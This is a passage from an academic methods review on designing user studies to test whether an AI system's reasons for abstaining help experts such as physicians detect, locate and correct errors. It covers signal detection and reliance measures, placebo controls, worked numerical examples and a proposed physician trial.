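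This suggests that reasons for abstaining could become more useful over time. A radiologist might learn over several months that the system is usually right to abstain on blurred scans but too cautious with elderly patients. To learn this, she would need to see both the withheld answers and the true diagnoses afterwards. But feedback is often incomplete. A biopsy may show whether a suspicious spot is cancer, but patients whose scans looked clear seldom have one, so missed cancers can stay hidden for years.

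The best-supported domain property is the expert's skill relative to the model's. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate its effect with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate on both fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With the AI, they reached 69% and 90%, so they did worse than the AI alone on reviews but better than either alone on birds.

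Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation. If people had followed the AI on a random half of the cases, they would have scored 64% on reviews and 77% on birds, but they beat those scores by five and 13 points.

The relevant comparison is between the accuracy of experts and the model on the cases where the model abstains. A model can be better than an expert overall but much worse on these cases. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, unaided clinicians were far more accurate than the model on them. Reasons for abstaining should help most when experts can do better than the model on these cases but still make avoidable mistakes.

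Skill may also make experts more confident in their own answers, and so more likely to dismiss a good reason for doubt. In the first puzzle experiment, the students who were least confident in their own answer switched to a conflicting AI answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident.

### Radiologists, fact-checkers and lawyers

These properties give different predictions for different professions. Apart from the clinicians' results, the entries in this table are conjecture about typical work.

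| | Chest X-rays | Fact-checking | Contract review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the expert check the reason? | Quickly, if the image is blurred | Yes, but slowly if the sources are long | Yes, by reading the clauses |
| Can they get what is missing? | Often, with a new image or test | Sometimes, by contacting a source | Often, by asking the client |
| Labels per case | Several | Usually one | Many |
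| Costlier mistake | Usually a miss | Often a wrong published verdict | Usually a missed clause |
| Feedback | Partial, after days or months | Irregular, from complaints | Years later, if ever |
| Better on withheld cases | Clinicians, in one study with deliberately chosen abstentions | Unknown | Unknown |

For X-rays, an explanation such as "the lower left of the image is blurred" should help if the patient is still in the department and a technician can take another image. "This patient is unlike the training data" should help less, since the radiologist can't check it by looking unless the difference is obvious. When several possible diagnoses are on the screen, even a simple reason for abstaining might prevent some misses.

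In fact-checking, explanations of conflicting evidence should be more useful for a claim with thirty long sources than for one with two short documents. An explanation that identifies missing evidence could be even more useful if the fact-checker can contact someone who might supply it. The experiment by Warren and colleagues tested neither situation.

Abstention explanations may help most in contract review. Suppose a system abstains when asked whether a client can end a lease early, and gives as its reason that clause 14 and an appendix contradict each other. A lawyer might need an hour to find the contradiction but only two minutes to confirm it, and she could ask the client whether a later amendment resolved it. But she may never learn whether her reading was right, so she would have little chance to discover which of the system's reasons to trust. The LSAT experiment can't settle this,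 despite its connection with law, because its participants were science and engineering students and each question contained everything they needed to answer it.

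## Which outcomes a user study should measure

A user study should measure detection, localisation and correction separately, because an expert can detect an error, and even locate it, without correcting it. Her final answer alone would not show that she had detected and located the error. If the study recorded only whether she noticed a problem, it would miss her failure to correct it.

### Detecting wrong outputs

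To measure error detection, researchers can show experts a mixture of right and wrong outputs and ask them to flag the wrong ones. They need two numbers, because someone who flags everything will catch every error:

hit rate = wrong outputs flagged / all wrong outputs

false-alarm rate = right outputs flagged / all right outputs

In an invented study, experts check 40 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

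| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Right outputs flagged | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | −0.14 |

With the reasons, experts caught three more errors but also flagged three more right answers, so their accuracy did not change. A researcher who looked only at the hit rate would conclude that the reasons worked.

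The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they raise the alarm. The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion, that wrong outputs arouse more on average, and that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds. The expert flags any output that arouses more suspicion than her personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, and the criterion is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

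d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Without reasons, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.09 and c is 0.29. With reasons, the two z values are 0.67 and −0.39, so d′ is 1.06 and c is −0.14.

A d′ of 0 means that the expert can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means she flags them readily. In the example, d′ hardly moved while c fell from positive to negative, so the reasons made the experts readier to flag outputs but hardly better at telling right ones from wrong ones. An instruction to check every answer carefully might have had the same effect. If the reasons had raised the hits to 15 and left the false alarms at 4, d′ would have risen to 1.52.

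*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised "appropriate reliance", which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But explanations did not make people significantly better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations made people follow advice more often, and the increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = .387). The paper warns against treating the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

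Accuracy also depends on how many errors the researchers put in the study. In the thousand-case example, the system showed 800 answers, of which 70 were wrong. If experts kept the hit and false-alarm rates from the table, reasons would help them catch about 10 more errors but cause about 110 more false alarms. Their accuracy would fall from 78% without reasons to 66% with them, although in the study it was 70% in both conditions. People tend to flag less when errors are rare, so the rates would probably not be exactly the same.

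Sensitivity (d′) is infinite if an expert flags all of the wrong outputs or none of the right ones, which happens easily with 20 of each. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total. If the two bell curves have different widths, d′ can also change when only the threshold has moved. Researchers can check for unequal widths by asking experts to rate their suspicion on a scale, then calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at several cut-offs.

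### Locating the mistake

For localisation, a panel of experts first marks the part of each output that is wrong. Participants then mark what they think is wrong, and the researchers calculate the overlap:

overlap = parts marked by both / parts marked by either

If the panel marks sentences 3 and 4 of a discharge summary and a doctor marks sentences 4, 5 and 6, they share one of the four marked sentences, so the overlap is 0.25. The F1 score, which the prostate studies used for lesions, gives a higher value for partial overlap. It divides twice the number of shared sentences by the sum of the two lists' lengths, which here gives 2/5, or 0.4.

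Neither score measures whether the doctor found the part that matters. If sentence 3 contains the wrong dose and sentence 4 only states its consequences, she earned her score without finding the cause. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) describes the same problem with explanations. One system answered a question correctly but cited only one of the two relevant facts, so its explanation got an F1 of 0.5. The missing fact contained the answer, so a user could not check the answer from the explanation.

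Schuff and colleagues built three systems that tied explanations more closely to answers. All three scored lower than the older system they were based on when answers and explanations were measured with a combined F1 (49.0 to 50.7, compared with 52.5). Yet in a user study, their systems made people better at judging whether answers were correct. A study of localisation should therefore also record whether participants marked the decisive mistake, which the panel must choose in advance.

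The localisation score should cover every wrong output, with a zero for each error the participant did not notice. If researchers average only over detected errors, reasons that help participants detect harder errors could make localisation look worse.

### Correcting outputs without spoiling others

An expert who changes outputs can also turn right answers into wrong ones, so correction needs a pair of measures too:

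correction rate = wrong outputs replaced with the right answer / all wrong outputs

spoiling rate = right outputs replaced with a wrong answer / all right outputs

To continue the example, suppose experts who see no reasons fix 9 of the 12 errors they flag and spoil 2 right answers. Experts who see reasons fix 11 of the 15 errors they flag and spoil 3 right answers. The correction rate rises from 45% to 55%, the spoiling rate rises from 10% to 15%, and the final number of right outputs rises from 27 to 28.

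The correction rate is the hit rate multiplied by the share of detected errors that the experts fix. That share was 75% without reasons and 73% with them, so the whole gain came from flagging more outputs. The reasons didn't help experts find the right answer once they knew something was wrong. For multiple-choice tasks with many options, this calculation can show whether an explanation helps experts fix errors as well as detect them.

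Speed matters as well:

time per correct fix = total time spent on all outputs / number of correct fixes

The total time has to include time spent on right outputs, because reasons can also lead experts to check false alarms. If the 40 outputs take 40 minutes without reasons and 60 minutes with them, each fix takes an average of 4.4 minutes without reasons and 5.5 with them. The extra 20 minutes led to two more fixes, but one more right answer was changed to a wrong one, so the hospital or law firm would use 20 minutes of an expert's time to get one more right output.

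### Weighting mistakes by their cost

All of these measures treat a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. To weight them, let M again be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm:

total cost = M × misses + F × false alarms

In the 40-output example, if M is the harm from a miss and F is the harm from a false alarm, the total harm is 8M + 4F without reasons and 5M + 7F with them. Reasons therefore reduce the total harm when a miss is more harmful than a false alarm. If the less harmful error counts as 1, reasons lower the total from 44 to 32 when a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, and raise it from 28 to 40 when a false alarm is five times as harmful as a miss.

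Making experts more suspicious can therefore be worthwhile even when d′ doesn't improve. But a designer who wants only more suspicion may be able to get it with less computation than it takes to calculate a reason for every case.

Researchers should choose the weights before they see the data, because the weights can reverse the result. If the experts can't agree on weights, the study can report the ratio of the weights at which the preferred option changes, which is 1 here. A study of final decisions should count unfixed errors instead of misses, and correct answers that experts changed to wrong ones instead of false alarms, because noticing an error doesn't help a patient unless the doctor fixes it.

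*Explanations are a Means to an End* shows another way to account for how bad each error is, using a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and not doing a biopsy scores ε, a number between 0 and 1. The best policy is to do the biopsy only when the probability of disease is above ε, so ε sets the threshold for acting, as the ratio of M to F did in the previous section.

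### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

An expert who accepts a right answer may have been persuaded by it, or she may have had the same answer in mind already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by asking people to decide first, then showing the AI's advice and letting them change their decision. They define two measures:

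relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions changed to follow right advice / all wrong first decisions that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept despite wrong advice / all right first decisions that met wrong advice

For example, if a radiologist's first diagnosis is wrong on ten scans where the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's diagnosis on six of them, her relative AI reliance is 60%. If her first diagnosis is right on eight scans where the AI is wrong, and she keeps it on six of them, her relative self-reliance is 75%. Both measures would be 100% if she always settled on the correct diagnosis in these cases.

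Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 lay participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it.

| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (p = .05), and the fall in self-reliance was not significant (p = .54). The researchers' conclusion that people did not just follow the AI more often is too strong. They argue that self-reliance would otherwise have dropped significantly, but by a rough calculation from their test statistic, the true change in self-reliance could be anything from a fall of 10 points, which would match the rise in AI reliance, to a rise of 5.

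They also interpret self-reliance of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But without explanations, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI recommended. With explanations, the two figures were 38.9% and 30.5%. If we treat these as hit and false-alarm rates for switching, d′ rises from about 0.04 to 0.23, which means explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong, but they still did so poorly.

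A study has to report both self-reliance and AI reliance, because a high level of either can come from stubbornness or credulity rather than good judgment. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Reporting only the first result would have made examples look like a clear success.

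The measures leave out every case in which the person's first decision matches the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whose opinion the person is relying on. In a study of AI uncertainty, however, the cases where the expert and the AI make the same mistake are important. No disagreement alerts the expert to these mistakes, so a warning about the system's uncertainty may be the only thing that prompts a second look. Researchers should count how often experts correct these shared errors and report it separately.

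### The best attainable score

Even a perfect decision-maker would sometimes be wrong, because the information on the screen doesn't always determine the right answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's scores with the best score anyone could expect from that information.

A study can measure reliance by having a person who has her own answer see the AI's answer and choose between the two. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's. The baseline is the higher of two scores, one from always choosing the AI's answer and the other from always choosing the person's. The benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each answer is to be right, given everything on the screen.

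Imagine 100 scans on which a radiologist and an AI disagree, and exactly one of them is right each time:

| | Scans | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Blurred | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Always following the AI gives 55 right answers, which is the baseline. Following the AI on sharp scans and the radiologist on blurred ones gives 75. That is the most anyone could expect if they knew only whether each scan was sharp, so the possible gain is 20 more right answers.

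Now suppose the radiologist follows the AI on 70 scans and ends up with 60 right answers. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70 times would choose the 60 sharp scans and 10 of the blurred ones, and would expect 70 right answers. Guo and colleagues use this figure to divide the shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (75 − 70) / 20 = 25%

discrimination loss = (70 − 60) / 20 = 50%

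The radiologist follows the AI slightly too often, but she loses twice as much by following it on the wrong scans as by following it too often. Telling her to trust the AI less would address how often she follows it, while a reason such as "this scan is blurred" could help her decide which scans to follow it on.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-test experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found this pattern. People relied on the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from failing to tell when the AI was likely to be right. The usual definition of overreliance, accepting wrong answers, does not separate these two problems.

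Researchers can also use the benchmark before a study starts to check whether an explanation could help. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that ideal use of both was hardly better than always following the AI. *Explanations are a Means to an End* runs a similar check on hospital records and chest X-rays, with ε set at 0.5. The best use of the patient's information raised the score by about 0.12, about a quarter of the score a fixed policy could achieve, so there was room for explanations to help.

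The same paper proves that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the patient's information and the prediction, because the software calculates the explanation from those two things. Explanations can help real people only because people miss some of what that information implies. This fits the previous section's suggestion that a reason is most useful when it takes a long time to find.

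The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with scans or contracts, because a computer could match each case to its known answer and get a perfect score. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper estimate this way and a lower one by grouping similar cases. The true benchmark lies between the two, and the gap can be wide.

### When the system shows no answer

Neither approach works when the system abstains by withholding its answer. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can't be calculated because the expert has no advice to follow or reject. Guo and colleagues' reliance level is also undefined, because it covers only cases where the human's and the AI's answers differ.

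The two-step procedure still works if the reason takes the place of the advice. The expert decides, reads why the system abstained, and decides again. Researchers can then calculate:

recovery rate = first answers changed from wrong to right / all wrong first answers

abandonment rate = first answers changed from right to wrong / all right first answers

In the thousand-case example, the system withheld 200 answers and the expert was right on 160 of those cases. Suppose that after reading the reasons she corrects 16 of her 40 wrong answers and changes 6 of her 160 right answers to wrong ones. Her recovery rate is 40%, her abandonment rate is just under 4%, and she finishes with 170 right answers.

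Some of that improvement may come from the experts taking a second look. If experts who see only "no answer available" finish with 164 right answers, the reasons account for only six of the ten additional right answers.

Whether six more right answers is a large gain depends on how many more were possible. The adapted benchmark sets that limit. It is the best expected score from the records, the notice and the reason, without an AI answer. If the benchmark is 180, the reasons produced 6 of 16 possible further right answers, or 38%. If incomplete records lower the benchmark to 172, the reasons produced 6 of 8, or 75%. The gain is three percentage points in both cases, so a study that reported only that figure would not distinguish them.

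*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value of a piece of information as how much it could improve on the decisions that people or AI systems already make. To apply this to an abstention, researchers would take the decisions an expert makes when told only that the AI abstained, then calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do by combining those decisions with the AI's reason for abstaining.

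The calculation must include every action the expert can take in response, such as ordering a missing blood test. The score should also include the cost of the test, because otherwise the study would reward doctors for ordering every test available.

When the system hides its answer, researchers can still measure detection by asking experts to judge the stated reason. For instance, they could make some reasons false and ask experts to flag them. The formulas for d′ and c stay the same, but they now measure whether experts can recognise a false reason. Researchers can also see the hidden answers, so they can check separately whether reasons helped experts on wrongful abstentions.

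### Trust, satisfaction and perceived helpfulness

Questionnaires are much easier to run than these measurements, but their answers don't show whether experts make better decisions. More trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. In the 40-output example, experts who became more suspicious might report less trust, while those who read a persuasive but wrong explanation might report more.

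Trust ratings can also miss changes in behaviour. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, when people's first decision was wrong, those who saw explanations followed correct advice about nine percentage points more often than those who didn't, but the two groups' trust was practically the same. The researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action. Someone can distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is best.

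Ratings partly predict what people will do. Sun reports that in the fact-checking experiment, people who said they were more willing to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often (a correlation of 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people). But half of those recommendations were wrong, and the explanations that participants rated as helpful did not improve their decisions.

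In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues found that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed on the same decisions. They also found that results on a popular substitute task, in which participants read an explanation and predict the AI's answer, did not predict results on the actual decision task. The test in *Getting a CLUE* is a substitute of this kind, because people predicted whether a model would be certain.

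Self-reported understanding is also unreliable. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) found that explanations can create an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand a system better than they do, and that this illusion can lead to overreliance. A doctor may sincerely say she understood why the system abstained even if she didn't. A better test is to ask her what new information would have allowed it to answer.

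Subjective measures are still useful. Experts may switch off a system that irritates them even if it improves their decisions, and a study of a few hours won't reveal this unless researchers ask participants about it. Participants' comments can also explain a null result, for example by showing that nobody understood the word "entropy" on the screen. If two explanations lead to equally good decisions, the one experts prefer is the better choice.

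Confidence is more informative when researchers record it for each case and compare it with whether the expert's answer was correct, as in the skin-disease experiment with physicians. Average confidence can't show whether an expert knows which of her answers are likely to be wrong. It could rise because she has learned something or because a fluent explanation has reassured her.

### What healthcare studies have measured

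*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) covers 82 user studies found in a May 2024 search. All the studies used working AI models, and most participants had medical training.

| What the study measured | Studies, out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | 30 or 31 (the review gives both) |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
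| Confidence | 22 |
| Efficiency | 12 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Reliance | 2 |

Fewer than 30% of studies measured how well people performed the task with the AI's help. Studies most often measured users' understanding, but 17 of the 33 that did so relied only on users' own reports of how well they understood. Few studies measured efficiency, even though software can record time automatically.

The table's figure for reliance understates how often studies measured behaviour, because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine, which is an attitude. They class changes of decision after an explanation as "explanation power", the ability to make a user accept a prediction. Six studies measured how much users' predictions changed, and four others measured agreement with the system or a change in how users saw its results. However, a changed prediction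 is an improvement only if it is better than the user's first one.

The review has no separate category for detecting or correcting wrong outputs. Some of the 23 studies of performance may have reported results separately for right and wrong predictions, but the review's counts don't show how many. The evaluation included the model's certainty in only four studies, and in two of those it came up because the researchers analyzed participants' comments and found that it was missing from the explanation.

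## How to design and analyse a study with experts

Physicians who treat hospital patients with sudden breathlessness are a good choice for a full test of abstention explanations. Jabbour and colleagues recruited hundreds of such clinicians. The protocol described here keeps their three conditions (pneumonia, heart failure and COPD) and adds a reason for each abstention.

Each physician reads 24 patient records. For most patients, an AI tool scores all three conditions or withholds one score. The physician then decides which conditions the patient has. The main outcome is the share of withheld scores for which the physician correctly decides whether the patient has the condition.

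### Six groups of physicians

Researchers randomly assign each physician to one of six groups, which determines what appears in place of a withheld score.

| Group | What the physician sees |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the record, for every patient |
| All shown | The score, with no warning |
| Notice | "No score for heart failure." |
| Reason | "No score for heart failure because this patient's record has no BNP result." |
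| Placebo | "No score for heart failure because the assessment did not meet display criteria." |
| Some false reasons | True reasons for nine patients and false ones for three, such as "because this patient's chest X-ray is badly blurred" |

Comparing the reason group with the notice group measures the effect of adding a reason. Part of that effect may come from reading a longer message about heart failure, which could remind a physician to consider it. Comparing the reason group with the placebo group isolates the effect of the reason's content, because both groups read a message of about the same length but only the reason group learns anything about the patient from it.

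Suppose physicians are right on 50% of the withheld assessments with the notice, 55% with the placebo and 60% with the reason. Five of the ten percentage points gained then come from the extra text, and a designer could get those five just by rewording the notice.

Comparing the notice group with the group that sees every score measures the effect of withholding answers. Comparing the notice group with the group that has no AI measures the effect of the whole tool rather than the notice alone, because the notice group also sees scores for the other conditions.

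The study would need fewer physicians if each saw every type of message. But a physician who has read "no BNP result" several times will probably start checking for BNP whenever a notice appears without a reason. Mixing the messages could therefore hide part of the effect of giving reasons.

### The placebo and the false reasons

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most experiments compared explanations with no explanation. It describes a proposal to compare them with placebo explanations instead. It also cites an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a justification, even a meaningless one.

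*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) goes further and calls the comparison with no explanation flawed, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false should make people more satisfied. This is a strong objection to satisfaction ratings, but studies of decisions still need the notice group, because a hospital choosing between a notice and a reason needs to know the total difference between them. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends both kinds of control for studies that compare explanations.

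A placebo control can also show that the content of an explanation matters. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that people did significantly better on chess-puzzle tests when they received actionable explanations than placebo ones.

A placebo explanation has to be true of every abstention, so that it gives no information about any particular one. An explanation borrowed from another patient would have exactly the right style, but it could be false. For example, a physician can see that "this patient's record has no BNP result" is false if the record contains one, so the study would be testing the effect of a wrong reason. To check a placebo, researchers could show a few physicians the messages without the records and ask them to guess what is wrong with each record. The physicians should do no better than chance with the placebo.

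Only a separate group of physicians should see false reasons, because these could make them distrust the true ones. If every reason were false, physicians would soon ignore them all, so this group gets false reasons for only three of its 12 withheld scores. Researchers can compare its decisions about those three patients with the notice group's decisions about the same patients. They should also record what physicians do next, since a physician who wrongly believes that the X-ray is blurred might order another one and overlook the blood test that is actually missing.

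Reasons can also be partly wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this by asking 200 participants to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. A coloured band was meant to mark the part of each line that determined the answer, and the researchers moved the band so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that part. Participants' average accuracy was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively, where guessing would score 50%.

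An explanation that was 70% correct was therefore almost useless in this task. The researchers suggest that there may be a threshold below which extra errors do no further harm. But participants' accuracy with these explanations was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall. The researchers also deliberately chose a task in which participants could not use any other knowledge. A physician can check a partly wrong explanation against the patient's record, so the effect could be quite different.

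### Showing the withheld answer

In the basic design, physicians don't see the withheld score. Researchers could add a second factor by showing the score to half of the physicians in the notice, reason and placebo groups, with a warning that the system flagged it as unreliable. They could then test whether a reason helps physicians use a doubtful score well, and measure how often physicians detect and correct a wrong score.

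A reason could make a visible score seem less credible, or more credible because it discloses the tool's weakness. To compare the effect of reasons in the two versions, researchers would need three extra groups. Most teams would find it more practical to do this in a second study, after the first has shown whether reasons help at all.

### Choosing the patients

Of each physician's 24 patients, 12 have one of three scores withheld, eight have all three shown and four appear without AI. The tool therefore makes 60 predictions and withholds 12, for a coverage of 80%, as in the thousand-case example. To roughly match that example's error rates, seven of the 12 withheld predictions should be right and four of the 48 shown should be wrong.

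The seven wrongful abstentions show whether giving reasons for abstaining leads physicians to abandon correct judgements on patients the system could have assessed. The four wrong predictions show whether those reasons affect how carefully physicians check the scores the system does give. A study without these cases would miss some of the most likely side effects of giving reasons.

Researchers can use an oracle to choose which predictions to withhold, as in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, but only if they tell experts that the model abstained without explaining why. If researchers withhold a score because they know it is wrong, nothing in the model caused the abstention, so any reason on the screen would be made up.

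A study of explanations for abstention needs a real abstention mechanism, such as a confidence threshold, and abstentions with known causes. Researchers can create such abstentions by taking records that the model scores, deleting the BNP result and keeping the records on which the model then abstains. They know the missing result caused each abstention because the model scores the record again when they restore it. They can do the same by blurring X-rays.

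If reasons help in this setting, the next step is to use natural abstentions and reasons calculated by software. A smaller benefit would suggest that the calculated reasons are not accurate enough or that the natural causes are harder to act on. Researchers could also run the notice group twice, once with an oracle deciding when to abstain and once with the real mechanism. The difference would show how much physicians could gain from better abstention decisions.

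The true diagnoses must come from people who are not participants and have not seen the AI's predictions. For example, Jabbour and colleagues had a panel of physicians independently rate each condition from 1 (likely) to 4 (unlikely). They averaged the ratings and counted the condition as present if the average was below 2.5 and absent if it was above. Researchers should also report results without the patients whose average rating was close to the cut-off, since a participant who disagrees with a divided panel may not be wrong.

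The panel should see the complete record, including any BNP result that the researchers later delete. After the deletion, participants still need enough information to make a reasonable decision. Jabbour and colleagues piloted their cases with 15 physicians and revised them until the physicians consistently agreed that each case contained enough information to make the diagnoses.

### Instructions, evidence and order

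The study needs a comprehension check so that physicians don't take an abstention to mean "no heart failure". Jabbour and colleagues used a similar check and also let participants return to the instructions later. Wolczynski and colleagues tested versions of their instructions on 360 people before their experiment.

The timing of the comprehension check matters too. Wolczynski and colleagues excluded people who failed a check on the instructions for their own group. If one group's instructions were harder, the check could have removed more of its less attentive members and made the groups different. Baer and colleagues avoided this by screening people before assigning them to groups. The four groups that see abstention messages can share the same instructions, so their check can also come before assignment.

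All groups should have access to the same evidence. Otherwise, researchers can easily mistake the effect of extra evidence for the effect of an explanation. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues used language models in place of human readers to judge how wrong forecasts of a household's electricity use were likely to be. The models' average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.33 with only basic data, 3.81 when they also had statistics about the forecasting model, and 3.92 when they had both the statistics and a written explanation of them. The increase from 3.81 to 3.92 was not significant.

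For the same reason, an abstention explanation should not contain a fact about the patient that is missing from the other groups' records. If only the explanation mentions that the patient was lying down for the X-ray, experts who read it could make a better decision because they know that fact, whether or not it explains the abstention.

A time limit can also make evidence unequal. In the fact-checking experiment that Sun describes, the evidence and explanations disappeared when time ran out. Under a strict limit, a physician who reads the reason for an abstention has less time to read the patient's record. It is better to set no time limit for individual patients and to record how long each decision takes. These times would also help test Jabbour and colleagues' suggestion that abstention makes cases seem harder and pushes clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking. Some research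 links such thinking to more diagnostic errors.

To avoid the ordering problem in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the four patients without AI should appear at random points among the other 20, and each physician should see the patients in a different order. Each patient should also appear about equally often in every group.

Researchers must also decide whether to reveal the true diagnosis after each patient. Berger and colleagues found a link between feedback and useful explanations, so a study without feedback may underestimate how much reasons can help after months of use. But many physicians don't get prompt feedback at work. A short practice session with feedback, the same for all groups that see abstentions, would let participants learn how the tool behaves without changing the main test.

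### Participants and the task they perform

Lay participants are much cheaper than experts. Baer and colleagues paid £3 for a study they expected to take 20 minutes, while Jabbour and colleagues offered clinicians a $50 gift card for about the same time. Lay participants can help researchers find confusing instructions and software faults, but they can't show whether a physician would have noticed the missing blood test anyway, which largely determines whether the reason is useful.

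Experts and lay people may also react differently to false reasons. Baer and colleagues cite a bird identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which wrong explanations reduced accuracy particularly among non-experts. A study with lay participants could therefore overstate the danger of false reasons in a hospital.

People without the required expertise may sign up for studies meant for experts. Jabbour and colleagues noticed that 13 people had completed their survey unusually fast at an odd hour, asked them to verify their medical training, and excluded them after receiving no replies. Researchers who pay participants $50 or more should check each person's professional registration before the study begins.

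Language models are even cheaper than lay participants and might help to find a placebo that accidentally reveals information, but they are a poor substitute for experts. Lukassen and colleagues collected 2,730 judgements, all from the same two models. Collecting more would measure those models more precisely but wouldn't show how a tired physician would react.

A study with the right participants can still set the wrong task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a substitute, or proxy, task with the real decision, using photographs of 24 plates of food. In the proxy task, participants knew how much fat was on the plate and predicted whether the AI would say the fat exceeded a given percentage. In the real task, they judged whether it did, with the AI's help.

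Participants in the proxy task preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar plates. In the real task, people preferred and trusted explanations that listed the ingredients, but they recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar plates. The researchers suggest that proxy tasks force people to pay attention to explanations they might ignore when making a decision.

For abstention, the corresponding proxy is to ask physicians whether the tool would have given a score if the BNP result had been available. Researchers could ask this at the end of the study, but it can't replace the diagnoses. Buçinca and colleagues also found signs that people think harder when asked to talk through their decisions, so researchers should use that method only in pilot sessions.

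### Analysing the decisions

With 68 physicians in a group and 12 withheld assessments each, researchers would have 816 decisions per group. They can't treat these as 816 independent pieces of evidence, because a skilled physician will be right more often on all 12 and an easy patient will raise everyone's score. A mixed-effects model accounts for both:

log[p / (1 − p)] = baseline + group effect + physician effect + patient effect

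Here p is the probability of a right decision. The study aims to estimate the group effect. The physician and patient effects are random effects, meaning that the model treats the physicians and patients as samples from larger populations. Jabbour and colleagues used a model of this kind. A study of reasons should also let the effect of a reason vary between patients, because "no BNP result" may be very useful for one patient and irrelevant for another whose X-ray makes the diagnosis obvious.

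Before collecting data, researchers should publish the main outcome, the exact comparisons and the rules for excluding participants. This protocol has two main comparisons, reason against notice and reason against placebo. Testing both makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by comparing the smaller p-value with 0.025 and, if it is below that, the larger one with 0.05.

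A common mistake is to conclude that an effect differs between two sets of cases because it is significant in one but not in the other. Readers of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* could make this mistake. Explanations had a significant effect on whether participants followed the advice when it was right (p = .007) but not when it was wrong (p = .515), yet a direct test found no significant difference between the two effects.

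The same applies to domains. If reasons significantly help physicians but not fact-checkers, the effects could still be equal. Researchers need to run the same design in both professions and test the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects:

(reason − notice among physicians) − (reason − notice among fact-checkers)

A non-significant result doesn't show that reasons make no difference. Baer and colleagues therefore chose ten percentage points as the smallest drop in accuracy that mattered, and ran two tests. One was for any drop, and the other was for whether they could rule out a drop of ten points or more.

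| | Drop of 10 points ruled out | Drop of 10 points not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
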